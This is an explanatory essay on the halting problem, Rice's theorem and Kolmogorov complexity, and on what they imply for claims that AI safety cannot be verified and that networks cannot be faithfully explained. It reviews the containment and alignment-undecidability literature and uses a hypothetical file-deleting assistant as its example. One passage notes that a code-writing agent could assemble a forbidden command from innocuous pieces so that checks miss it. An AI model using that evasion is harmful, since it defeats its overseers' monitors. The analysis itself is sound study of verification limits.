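# The halting problem, incompressibility and the limits of analysing AI systems

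## The question and the concepts it needs

The halting problem is the question of whether a given computer program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program and input. Incompressibility is a separate limit, on how short descriptions can be. No method can shorten every file and still recover each original exactly. Writers on artificial intelligence now use these results to argue that no algorithm can verify that an AI is safe, and that no short account of a large neural network can be faithful to it.

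If the claims hold as worded, a regulator who asks a company for proof of safety, or for a readable and fully accurate explanation of its model, is asking for something that nobody can supply.

### Where the claims come from

The claim from undecidability got wide press coverage in 2021. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) imagined a machine far more intelligent than the most gifted people and asked if a program could predict, before the machine acts, whether it will harm anyone. They proved that no program can do this for arbitrary machines and inputs, and concluded that total containment is impossible in principle. Their corollary is that no single algorithm can solve "an arbitrary instance" of the problem. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, omits that phrase and says only that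 no single algorithm can determine "whether an AI would produce harm to the world".

Later versions are broader or stronger. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, moved the argument from harm to alignment (roughly, whether a system pursues the goals its designers intended). They too insist on the word "arbitrary". Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses the most sweeping wording in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, writing that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive general AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably".

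Accounts outside the journals tend to omit the qualifications. *The Verification Gap*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Melo and colleagues to support the conclusion that provable safety of general-purpose AI is "a computational impossibility", and recommends that policymakers stop pursuing it and manage the remaining risk instead. In October 2026 a Ukrainian news site ran a Russian-language article headlined *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI is proved mathematically"). It credits research in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*, where the logician Henry Gordon Rice published the underlying theorem in 1953.

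The claim from incompressibility began as a conjecture. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of numbers. Anyone can inspect all these numbers, yet nobody could say how the network tells a cat from a dog. They wrote that a meaningful understanding of such a network may be impossible, and that researchers should look for ways to prove this.

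Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proved that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs, and suggested that some current regulatory proposals demand something mathematically impossible. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that four conditions cannot all hold at once: the environment is complex, the AI performs well in it, people can interpret the explanation of the AI, and that explanation is completely faithful. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in AI Frontiers, makes a similar argument without a theorem. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and the essay considers it unlikely that anyone could distil the model's behaviour into a paragraph, since success would suggest that the model itself could be much simpler.

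### Programs and networks

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a person or machine can follow without judgement. A program is an algorithm in a form a computer can execute, and its input is the data it receives. Programs and inputs are both strings of bits, so one program can take another as its input, as a virus scanner does. Theorists usually reason about Turing machines, idealised computers with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given unlimited memory and time.

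A neural network is also a program, made up of a large store of numbers, called weights, and a fixed scheme of arithmetic that uses them. A typical unit in the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. With incoming numbers 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the total is 1 − 3 = −2, so the unit passes on 0. If the second weight is 1 instead, it passes on 4. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes language models as chaining together many simple operations of this sort on numbers that represent words. Engineers write the arithmetic, but an automatic process called training sets the weights, adjusting them little by little until the outputs improve.

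Many AI systems also make random choices, so the same question can get different answers. Suzuki and Wang handle this by counting the random numbers as part of the input, which makes the system an ordinary function that a computer can calculate.

Black-box analysis of such a system uses only its inputs and outputs, while white-box analysis also reads its code or weights. A toy system from Agarwal (2026), *No Certificate for Alignment*, illustrates the difference. It takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Agarwal counts the system as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. A system with threshold 0.04 therefore passes and one with threshold 0.06 fails, but their outputs differ only for numbers between 0.04 and 0.06. A black-box tester who never tries a number in that range cannot tell them apart, whereas a white-box analyst can read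 the threshold from the file. Reading the file is enough here because the system has only one parameter. A large network has billions, and none is labelled with what it does.

### Properties and verifiers

A semantic property is a property of what a program computes, regardless of how its code is written. If an engineer swaps two units in the same layer of a network, along with all their weights, the file changes but every output stays the same in exact arithmetic, so the network keeps all its semantic properties. Whether a program ever outputs the letter X is a semantic question. An example of a structural question, from Gumbau Mezquita, is whether the program's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. Safety is usually considered a semantic property, because people care about what the system does.

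A question of this kind is decidable if one algorithm stops with the right answer on every input. By Rice's theorem, any semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable over all programs.

A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and a property and returns a verdict on whether the system has the property. Agarwal sets out three demands that one might make of it:

- A sound verifier never certifies a system that lacks the property.
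- A complete verifier certifies every system that has it.
- A tractable verifier finishes in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of its input. For an input of size 100, a procedure that needs *n*² steps takes 10,000 of them, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰, which no computer will ever finish.

Any one of these demands is easy to meet alone. A verifier that rejects every system is sound, since it never certifies anything, and one that approves every system is complete. Both are fast but useless. The impossibility results concern combinations of the demands, so the statement "nobody can verify an AI" omits the most important detail, which is the combination the author means.

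### Short accounts and faithful ones

Lossless compression means encoding a file so that a decoder can recover the exact original. The ZIP format does this, whereas JPEG compression permanently discards detail. How far a file will shrink depends on how much pattern it contains. A million zeros reduce to one short instruction, while a record of a million coin tosses will almost certainly not shrink at all. The standard measure of how far a string can be compressed is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it.

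File size is relevant to explanation because of an old intuition that to understand something is to have a compact account of it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) opens with Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of planetary observations to three laws. Lillicrap and Kording compare two games. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found anything comparable for Go, despite a long tradition of instructional books. They say compactness has so far been necessary for anything they would call meaningful understanding.

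Suzuki and Wang need only the weaker half of that intuition, that an explanation must be short to be interpretable, because people can read and remember only so much. They don't claim that every short explanation is a good one. If no short explanation is completely faithful, then no interpretable one is either, so they never have to define "interpretable", which is notoriously hard to do.

"Faithful" also needs defining, because authors mean different things by it. Suzuki and Wang's complete faithfulness is a strict standard, which requires that the probability of each output can be computed to any desired precision from the explanation and any input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use "explanatory faithfulness" for an assessment of how well an explanation fits a model, which allows for degrees. Rao treats an explanation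 as a simpler function that imitates the original, and measures both the expected error, which is the average disagreement over the inputs met in practice, and the worst-case error, which is the largest disagreement on any input. An explanation that is badly wrong on one input in a billion can have a very small expected error and still have a large worst-case error.

### An assistant that must never delete everything

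Suppose a company builds an assistant to look after a customer's computer, and the assistant must never issue the command "delete all files". The command is one exact string, so it is clear what counts as a violation. Real safety requirements are much vaguer. Melo and colleagues set this vagueness aside by assuming a judge function, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. For this assistant, the judge is a one-line text comparison.

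The property is semantic, and some programs have it while others don't. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. That program has the property, while one that prints the forbidden command does not. The assistant could take any of four forms.

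In the *arbitrary program* case, the assistant can be any program. It might follow a two-line pattern that CSER describes, in which the first line runs another program and the second calls an unsafe function. If that function is the deletion command, and the other program never issues the command itself, the assistant deletes everything if and only if the other program finishes.

*The single-answer network.* The assistant is a trained network with fixed weights. It reads a request of at most 1,000 characters, runs its arithmetic once, and picks one command from a fixed menu that includes "delete all files". It does the same amount of arithmetic for every request and then stops.

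*The loop with a step limit.* The network is the same, but the software now adds each chosen command to the text and runs the network again, dropping the oldest text when the 1,000 characters are full. The loop ends when the network picks "finished" or a counter reaches 500 rounds. Melo and colleagues describe deployed language models similarly, saying that nothing guarantees in advance that a model will produce its end marker, so the software stops it after a fixed number of steps.

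In *an agent that writes and runs its own code*, the network writes programs, the computer executes them with no limit on how long they run, and the results go back to the network. The forbidden command need not appear in anything the network writes, because a script can assemble it from harmless-looking pieces. Anyone checking this assistant has to consider the network together with every program it might write. A classification of agents cited by Melo and colleagues places systems that create and execute their own code beyond preset constraints at the highest level of autonomy.

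The same assistant illustrates the claim about explanation. An engineer might want an explanation that lets them predict every command the assistant will issue for every request, or might only want to know why it never issues the deletion command.

### Five checks

Drawing a conclusion about one of these assistants from a theorem about all programs, or about all strings of bits, requires further assumptions. The following five checks, made in order, identify those assumptions.

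1. One system or all systems: does the claim concern a particular system, or a single method that has to work on every system anyone could build?
2. Finite or unbounded: does the system have a limited number of inputs and steps, or does the proof depend on unlimited memory or time?
3. Hard cases real or only possible: do the cases that defeat the analysis occur among the systems people build and use, or has somebody shown only that such cases exist?
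4. Conclusion proved or only suggested: does the stated conclusion follow from the theorem, or does the author reach it with the help of an assumption that the theorem does not contain?
5. Explanation or full copy: does the purpose at hand require an account that reproduces everything the network does, or one that answers a narrower question about it?

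## Why no program can decide what every program will do

All the undecidability claims about AI go back to one short argument about programs that stop and programs that don't.

### The halting proof

Suppose somebody has written a program called `halts`. It takes the text of any program, always finishes, and returns "yes" if that program would eventually stop and "no" if it would run forever. (If the program needs an input, write the input into its text.) Nobody has to know how `halts` works. Another programmer can now write this:

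```
program contrary:
    if halts(text of contrary) = "yes":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

Since `halts` always finishes, it returns one of its two answers. If the answer is "yes", `contrary` goes into an endless loop, so the answer is wrong. If it is "no", `contrary` stops at once, so the answer is also wrong. But `halts` was supposed to be right about every program, so `halts` cannot exist.

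Strachey (1965) published almost exactly this version in a letter to *The Computer Journal* titled "An impossible program". Turing had explained a proof to him in a railway carriage in 1953, but Strachey promptly forgot the details and had an uneasy feeling that the proof must be long or complicated.

The argument also shows where real candidates fail. For example, a candidate might simulate a program for a million steps and return "no" if it hasn't stopped by then. The matching `contrary` begins by running this candidate on `contrary`'s own text, which takes more than a million steps. The candidate therefore returns "no", and `contrary` then stops. Anyone who follows the reasoning knows the right answer in this case. A candidate with a large enough limit would find it too, but would fail on its own version of `contrary`. Every candidate fails on some program, but the theorem doesn't provide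 a single program on which all candidates fail.

### How a program gets hold of its own code

The step that looks suspicious is the phrase "text of contrary" inside `contrary`. A program can't simply quote itself in full, because the quotation plus the rest of the program would be longer than the program. It can, however, compute its own text. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of course notes, gives an example in the language Python:

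```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program, with a gap (`%r`) where the template's own text belongs. The second line fills the gap with the template and prints the result, which is these same two lines.

The notes prove that any program can do the same if it is built in two parts, A and B. A only writes out the text of B. B reads that text and works out the text of A, since A is just the program that writes what B has read. B then puts A's text in front of its own and can pass the text of the whole program to any other routine, including `halts`. This avoids an infinite regress because B works out A's text instead of containing a copy of it. The logician Stephen Kleene published the general result in 1938. *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) discusses eighteen results that depend on the theorem, which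 has a one-line proof.

*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out a common textbook version of the proof that doesn't need this construction. A program *q* takes another program *p* as its input, calls the decider to find out whether *p* would stop if given its own text, and then does the opposite. Running *q* on itself produces the contradiction, and doing so is no stranger than using a compression program to compress its own file.

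Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It can be pictured as a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text. A cell contains 1 if the row's program stops on the column's text, and 0 if it doesn't. The row for *q* must reverse each entry on the diagonal, so if the diagonal begins 0, 0, 1, the row for *q* begins 1, 1, 0. That row differs from the first row in the first column, from the second row in the second column, and so on, so *q* has no row in a table that was supposed to list every program.

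Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, used the diagonal method to prove that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine will go on printing digits forever. From this he derived that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" doesn't occur in the paper, whose machines are meant to run forever. Kleene published the halting version in 1952, and Martin Davis named it in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable, with qualifications, to credit Turing with the halting result, because the printing and halting problems are almost identical: a programmer can make any program print a special symbol just before it stops.

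Turing's own version is a closer fit for the assistant that must never delete everything. If the command "delete all files" replaces the symbol 0, then no program can decide for every possible assistant whether it will ever issue that command.

### Rice's theorem and its proof

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that, like stopping and printing, every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable over all programs. Lecture slides from Brown University call semantic properties "extensional", and those that only some programs have "non-trivial".

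The proof is a reduction: it turns a decider for the property into a decider for halting, which cannot exist. The safety case comes first. Suppose `is_safe` takes the text of any assistant and returns "yes" exactly when that assistant never issues the deletion command. Choose any program P, and write this assistant:

```
program assistant(request):
    simulate P, discarding everything P outputs
    issue "delete all files"
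```

This is CSER's two-line pattern with one change: the assistant only simulates P and discards its output, so P may be a program that issues the command itself. If P runs forever, the assistant never reaches its second line, so it is unsafe exactly if P halts. A halting decider now takes three lines:

```
program halts(P):
    write the text of assistant, with P in its first line
    if is_safe(that text) = "yes": return "no"
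    else: return "yes"
```

This program writes the assistant's text and passes it to `is_safe` without running the assistant, so it finishes even when P would not. Since no halting decider exists, `is_safe` can't exist either.

The same construction works for any other property S of the kind Rice described. Suppose that a program that runs forever and outputs nothing lacks S. (If it has S, the argument works with the opposite property, because swapping the answers of a decider for one gives a decider for the other.) Some program has S; call it G. A new program can simulate P, discard the output, and then do whatever G does with the input. If P stops, the new program computes what G computes, so it has S. If P never stops, the new program computes nothing, like the endless program, so it lacks S. Anyone who could decide S could therefore decide whether P stops. In the safety case, S is "issues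 the deletion command on some request", and G is a program that issues it immediately.

Deleting files is an action, whereas Rice's theorem concerns what a program outputs. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider treat actions as output by using a model in which every security-relevant event also leaves a record on a separate output tape. One example policy is that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a hard disk that a computer needs to start. They note that making sure a program never produces a prohibited event is equivalent to solving the halting problem.

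Of the four assistants, only the arbitrary program can have any P in its first line. The single-answer network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it cannot simulate a program that runs for longer than that. The loop with a step limit has the same restriction because it stops after 500 rounds. The agent that writes and runs its own code could execute the two-line script, but one agent with fixed weights is one program, and the proof needs a different assistant for every P.

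### What running a program can confirm

Halting is undecidable, but we can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. If it never stops, we wait forever, because we can't tell just by waiting that it won't stop a minute later. Such a question is called semi-decidable, meaning that some method confirms every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no".

Some programs that run forever can be detected. If a program returns to the same state, with the same memory contents and next instruction, it will repeat the cycle forever. Hamkins and Nenu attribute the difficulty to programs that run forever without repeating themselves. One of their examples searches for twin primes, which are pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13, and prints a digit for each new pair. If the pairs ran out, the program would keep testing larger numbers without ever returning to an earlier state.

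No general method can identify every program that runs forever. If one existed, we could run it alongside any program, alternating one step of each. Either the program would stop or the method would eventually report that it never will, so the combination would decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

"Never does X" is a property of the second kind. A tester can look for a violation by trying the first request for one step, then the first two requests for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on. If any request ever leads to the deletion command, this procedure will find it. If none does, the procedure runs forever, and a billion rounds without finding one prove nothing about the next round. Theorists call such properties co-recursively enumerable. A long enough search will therefore show a regulator that an unsafe system is unsafe, but showing that a system is safe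 on unlimited inputs requires an argument.

Preventing a violation can be easier than predicting it. Hamlen and colleagues describe execution monitors, which watch a program as it runs and step in when the next event would violate a policy. Such a monitor can enforce the boot-sector policy on any program without deciding whether the program would have violated it.

It is harder still to decide whether a program will answer every one of infinitely many possible requests. Running the program can never confirm this, and in general can't refute it either, because a program that has not yet answered might still do so. Turing's original question, whether a machine prints digits without end, is in the same class, and Hamkins and Nenu show that it is strictly harder than the halting problem.

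### The conditions the proof depends on

Rice's proof needs a decider that takes any program as input, because P can be any program. Symons and Horner (2019) concede in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* that probably no practising scientist in software verification is trying to build one. Restricting the programs can make a question easy to decide. If a language has no loops and no way for a program to call itself, each instruction runs at most once. Every program in the language therefore stops, and a halting decider for it only has to return "yes".

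The proof also requires unlimited memory and time. A machine whose entire state fits in 20 bits has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible states. If it gets no further input and hasn't stopped after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. Halting is therefore decidable for such machines, though the number of steps to check doubles with every extra bit.

A guarantee that every run stops is not enough to escape Rice's theorem. Consider an assistant whose request is a whole number *n* of any size:

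```
program patient(n):
    simulate P for n steps, discarding everything P outputs
    if P has stopped: issue "delete all files"
    else: issue "finished"
```

This assistant answers every request and stops, but a request that makes it delete everything exists if and only if P halts, so its safety is still undecidable. Rice noted in 1953 that restricting the theorem to functions that always return a value does not help. Melo, Máximo and colleagues argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that guaranteed halting makes an AI's other properties decidable. That is true of their example, a network with fixed-length inputs, but `patient` shows that it is not true in general. The number of possible inputs must also be limited.

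The third condition is exactness, which means that the verifier must be both sound and complete. For the policy that a program must eventually stop, Hamlen and colleagues give a simple rule that relaxes this condition by approving only programs that stop within 100 steps. The rule never approves an endless program, but it rejects every program that would have stopped at step 101 or later. Lecture notes from the University of Oregon describe the trade-off as a choice of any two from three properties: an analysis can be automatic, certain to terminate, or exact. Running a program and waiting for it to stop gives up certain termination, while the 100-step rule gives up exactness. If the analysis isn't automatic, a person has to find the proof.

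Finally, the property must be semantic, meaning that it depends only on what the program computes. Whether a program's code has under 100 lines is a structural question, and decidable. But it is a semantic question whether somebody could rewrite the program in under 100 lines, each of at most 80 characters, without changing what it computes. Some programs have this property, and others must lack it, because there are only finitely many texts of that size and infinitely many different things to compute. Rice's theorem therefore applies, and the question is undecidable.

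Running time isn't semantic in this sense either, since a fast program and a slow one can compute the same thing. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of whether a program stops within 100 steps on every input, which is decidable. The program can read at most 100 symbols in 100 steps, so a checker only has to try every input up to that length.

### Verifiers that may answer "don't know"

The contradiction disappears if a verifier can leave some cases undecided. Suppose a verifier always finishes and returns "stops", "runs forever" or "don't know", and that it is sound, meaning its definite answers are never wrong. A new version of `contrary` loops forever if the verifier returns "stops" for it, and stops otherwise. Either definite answer would be wrong, so the verifier must return "don't know", and `contrary` then stops.

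A person who knows that the verifier is sound can work out that `contrary` stops and add that case to the verifier by hand. The improved verifier will have its own `contrary`, which someone can add in turn, and so on without end. In 1936 Turing noticed something similar about the sequence of digits that records which machines print forever. As far as he knew, people could calculate as many of its digits as they liked, but not with a single procedure. After enough digits, they would need "an essentially new method" to calculate more.

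The theorem does not rule out deciding whether a single program stops. That question is trivially decidable in the technical sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. But people want a proof of which answer is right. Such proofs can be very short, even when they cover infinitely many inputs. For example, a program that takes a whole number and keeps subtracting 1 until it reaches 0 will stop whatever number it starts from. Turing noted in a footnote that the question can often be settled for certain classes of machines although no general process exists, and Rice wrote that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". CSER compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure proves or disproves every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

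Kurt Gödel discovered in 1931 that formal proof has a limit too, and this limit also follows from the halting result. It applies to any formal system of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check and which proves nothing false about which programs halt. If such a system could prove, for every program, either that the program halts or that it doesn't, a computer could decide halting by listing all possible proofs in order until it found the one it needed. The University of Chicago's *CS 245 — Lecture 24* derives incompleteness from this search. Since no program can decide halting, the system must leave some program unsettled. That program must run forever, because in any system strong enough to describe computations step by step, a record of a run that stops is a proof of halting. The University of Basel's lecture handout *Rice's Theorem* states that, as a consequence, no proof system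 for arithmetic is both sound and complete. Many individual programs can still be proved to halt or to run forever, but for every such system there are programs that run forever and that the system cannot prove do so.

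## Why no method can shorten every file or find every shortest description

The limit on how short descriptions can be has a much simpler proof than the halting theorem. It only needs counting.

### Counting the short strings

No lossless method can shorten every three-bit string. There are eight such strings (000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111), but only seven shorter ones: four of two bits, two of one bit, and the empty string. A method that shortened all eight would have to give two of them the same shorter string, and a decoder would have no way to determine which original to restore.

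The same happens at every length. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, one too few to give each *n*-bit string its own shorter one.

The shortage is only one string if we want to save at least one bit, but it grows quickly if we want to save more. To save at least 10 bits, a method has to turn an *n*-bit string into one of at most *n* − 10 bits. There are only 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1 of those, so the method can shorten fewer than 1 in 512 strings by that much. For 20-bit strings, there are 1,048,576 originals and only 2,047 possible outputs.

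In *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, Shen (2015) imagines a company whose program compresses every sufficiently long file to at most 90% of its size, and asks why we wouldn't buy it. If 1,000 bits counts as long, the program would have to compress 2¹⁰⁰⁰ files into fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ strings. On average, more than 10²⁹ files would share each string.

### Why compressors work all the same

*DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* (Deutsch, 1996), which defines the format that the gzip program uses, mentions the counting argument in its introduction. It reports that English text still usually shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

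The format saves space in two ways. If a passage repeats something from the previous 32 kilobytes, the compressor replaces it with a pointer that specifies how far back to go and how much to copy. It also gives common symbols shorter codes than rare ones. In one of Deutsch's examples, the symbol B gets the code 0, A gets 10, C gets 110 and D gets 111. This saves space if B is common. If all four symbols are equally common, the codes average 2.25 bits per symbol, which is worse than numbering the symbols with two bits each.

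A file of coin tosses has no useful repetitions, and no symbol is much more common than the others, so the compressor stores the data unchanged and adds a label marking it as uncompressed. The label makes the file slightly longer, by at most 5 bytes per 32-kilobyte block, or 0.015%.

Compressors work because the files people keep are a tiny, highly structured fraction of all possible files. Any one method can shrink fewer than one in 10^180,000 of all million-bit files by a factor of 2.5, yet ordinary English prose regularly compresses that much. We can't tell from the counting argument whether a particular file will shrink, and a compressor that shrank every file anyone has ever saved would not contradict the argument.

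A decompressor can make a file seem more compressible than it is by storing the file's contents. A byte has 256 possible values, so any given compressor can shrink at most 256 files to one byte. Arbital's *Most complex things are not very compressible* gives the example of a 10-kilobyte text that the program 7zip reduces to 2 kilobytes, and which is almost certainly not one of the 256. But somebody could write a decompressor that contains the whole text and prints it on receiving a single byte. The compressed file would then be one byte long and the decompressor 10 kilobytes longer, so a fair measure of compression has to count both.

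### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity does count both. The complexity of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*, and that program must contain everything needed to rebuild the string. A program can always include the whole string and print it, so K(*x*) is never more than a fixed number of bits above the length of *x*, as Chaitin notes in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (1974).

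Three people introduced the measure independently. According to Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Ray Solomonoff (1964) was interested in induction, Andrey Kolmogorov (1965) in information and Gregory Chaitin (1966) in randomness. Scientific American's *The Strange Story of the Algorithm Meant to Solve Life, the Universe* recounts that Solomonoff began in 1942, aged 16, by looking for a method that would find the simplest explanation of any data.

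K depends on the programming language, since a string's shortest program may be shorter in Python than in C++. According to the invariance theorem, changing the language changes K by at most a constant, which depends on the two languages but not on the string. The proof uses an interpreter for language B, written in language A, with a length of *c* bits. Putting this interpreter in front of a program in B makes a program in A, so the shortest description in A is at most *c* bits longer than the shortest one in B. The same argument works in the other direction. Shen compares the combined program to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that carries its own decompression program.

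Suppose each interpreter takes a million bits. For a network whose weights fill a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, switching languages changes K by at most one part in eight million of the file's length. For a 20-bit string, the million-bit constant is far larger than the string, so the complexity of a single short string means very little.

Programs are strings too, so the counting argument applies to K. Shen shows that for any *n*, fewer than 1% of *n*-bit strings have a complexity below *n* − 7. Almost all strings are therefore incompressible, meaning their complexity is close to their length. Rao applies the same count to AI models by treating each model as a function whose complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. At most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 functions have a complexity of *k* bits or less.

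A file can have high complexity and still contain little to understand. Coin tosses have the highest complexity, so theorists have a separate measure, sophistication, that leaves out the noise.

### Why no program computes K

An obvious way to look for K(*x*) is to run every program in turn, starting with the shortest, until one prints *x*, but this search gets stuck at the first program that never finishes.

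No cleverer method can succeed on every string either. Suppose somebody has written a routine `K` that always finishes and returns the right number. Another programmer can then write this:

```
program find:
    for each string x, shortest first:
        if K(x) >= 1,000,000:
            print x and stop
```

Only finitely many programs are shorter than a million bits, and there are infinitely many strings, so some strings have no description shorter than a million bits. `find` prints the first of them. But `find` is itself a description of that string. If the routine `K` takes up 500,000 bits, `find` is only slightly longer, so the string has a description well under a million bits. This is a contradiction, so `K` cannot exist. Writing a longer routine leads to the same contradiction, because the programmer can replace the million in `find` with a trillion, which adds only a few bits.

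The argument is a version of a paradox that the philosopher Bertrand Russell credited in 1908 to a librarian, G. G. Berry. Bédard's wording is "The smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that describes the number in nineteen syllables. The contradiction is hard to explain in English because nobody has defined exactly what counts as a description. With programs the definition is exact, so we have to reject the assumption that somebody can compute K.

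A halting decider would let us compute K. We could go through programs from shortest to longest, skip those that never stop, run each of the others to the end, and return the length of the first one that prints *x*. Since no program computes K, no halting decider exists. This is a second proof of the halting theorem, and it doesn't require a program to obtain its own code. Conversely, we could build a halting decider from a routine for K.

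Chaitin found that we could solve both problems up to any given program size if we knew how many programs up to that size stop. For example, there are seven programs of at most two bits, counting the empty one. If we know that exactly three of them stop, we can run all seven side by side until three have stopped, and we then know that the other four never will. For programs of up to *n* bits, the number that stop fits into *n* + 1 bits. With that number, we can work out which of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 programs stop and find the complexity of every string whose complexity is at most *n*. But no algorithm can compute this number for every *n*.

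Upper bounds on K are easy to get. A compressed file with its decompressor attached is a description, so its size is an upper bound. Scientific American quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who suggests using gzip as "a crude approximation". We can also run all short programs for more and more steps, which gives bounds that fall until they reach K(*x*), but in general we can't tell when they have. "K(*x*) is at most *n*" is therefore semi-decidable, just like "this program halts". Failing to compress a file doesn't prove that it has no shorter description. Gzip compresses the binary digits of pi no better than it compresses coin tosses, yet a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants.

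### Chaitin's theorem

People can prove that particular programs run forever, but Chaitin showed in 1974 that they cannot prove that a particular string has no short description, except for small complexities.

His theorem concerns any formal theory that can express statements about K, whose proofs a computer can check, and which is sound, meaning here that it proves nothing false about K. For each such theory there is a constant *c* such that, once *n* is larger than *c*, the theory doesn't prove "K(*x*) is greater than *n*" for any string *x*. The proof uses a program very similar to `find`:

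```
program search:
    for each proof in the theory, shortest first:
        if it proves "K(x) > 1,000,000" for some string x:
            print x and stop
```

This program consists of a proof checker and a few more lines. Suppose it is 100,000 bits long. If it ever found such a proof, it would print *x*, so K(*x*) would be at most 100,000. But the theory would have proved that K(*x*) is greater than a million. A sound theory can't prove a false statement, so `search` runs forever and no such proof exists. The same argument works for any number larger than the length of the program containing it.

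The constant is small compared with the size of modern files. Shen roughly estimates that it doesn't exceed 100,000 for most natural choices, even for set theory, in which mathematicians can carry out practically all of their proofs. Chaitin's tutorial *The Limits of Mathematics* gives a version of the result in LISP code, where a theory of complexity N cannot prove that a specific object has a complexity above N + 4,696. Baez (2016), in *Surprises in Logic*, calls the barrier "surprisingly low".

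Shen uses an example to show how strange this is. If you toss a coin a million times and write down the result, the chance that the string's complexity is 100,000 or less is below one in a number with 270,000 digits. We can therefore be as certain as we are of anything that its complexity is above 100,000, yet there is no proof of this in arithmetic or set theory.

Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, traces the limit on proving complexity to the halting problem. To prove that K(*x*) is greater than *n*, a theory has to rule out every program of up to *n* bits as a source of *x*. Some of these programs stop and print something else, and the theory can prove that some others run forever. But for every such theory, there is at least one program that runs forever without the theory being able to prove it. The theory can't rule out that this program will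 stop and print *x*, so it can't prove that *x* has a complexity higher than the program's length.

Raatikainen uses this to argue that the constant doesn't measure how powerful a theory is, contrary to a popular reading of the theorem that Chaitin himself encouraged. Theories of enormously different strength can have the same constant. With a specially chosen way of numbering programs, it is even zero for all of them, from very weak arithmetic up to set theory. The constant depends on the programming language as well as the theory, so a low constant doesn't mean the theory is weak.

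We could add an axiom stating that the complexity of the million coin tosses is greater than 100,000. The enlarged theory would prove this trivially, but the axiom would have to contain all million tosses. Chaitin calculates that it generally takes about *n* bits of axioms to prove that a particular *n*-bit string is incompressible. Our only reason to believe the new axiom would be the counting argument.

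### What this means for a large network

The weights of a network are a string of bits, so these limits apply to them. A network with ten billion weights of 16 bits each has 160 billion bits in total. By Shen's estimate, standard mathematics cannot prove that the complexity of this string is above 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. Nobody can therefore prove that a very large network lacks a much shorter description, even if it does lack one.

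The file that stores a network can be more complex than the function the network computes. If every weight leading out of a unit is zero, the weights leading into it have no effect, so an engineer could fill them with random bits, making the file more complex without changing the function. Chaitin's argument applies to functions as well as files. A short program could search for a proof that some network computes a function that no program under a million bits can compute, and then run that network on the input. If it found such a proof, it would itself compute that function, contradicting the proof.

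This undermines Lillicrap and Kording's hope that researchers might prove that trained networks cannot be meaningfully understood. If a meaningful understanding requires a compact description, and any short program counts as compact, no such proof is possible for a particular large network.

We can't conclude from this whether a short description is likely to exist. We can calculate the odds for a string of coin tosses, but training doesn't choose weights that way. The share of all strings that have short descriptions is therefore no guide to how far trained networks compress, which we have to find out by experiment.

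### Descriptions that have to run in reasonable time

K is poorly suited to practical purposes because it puts no limit on how long the shortest program may run. A 12-kilobyte program that prints a network's weights would be of little use if it took longer than the age of the universe to finish. Theorists therefore also study a time-limited version, Kᵗ(*x*), the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* within *t* steps, where *t* grows with the length of *x*.

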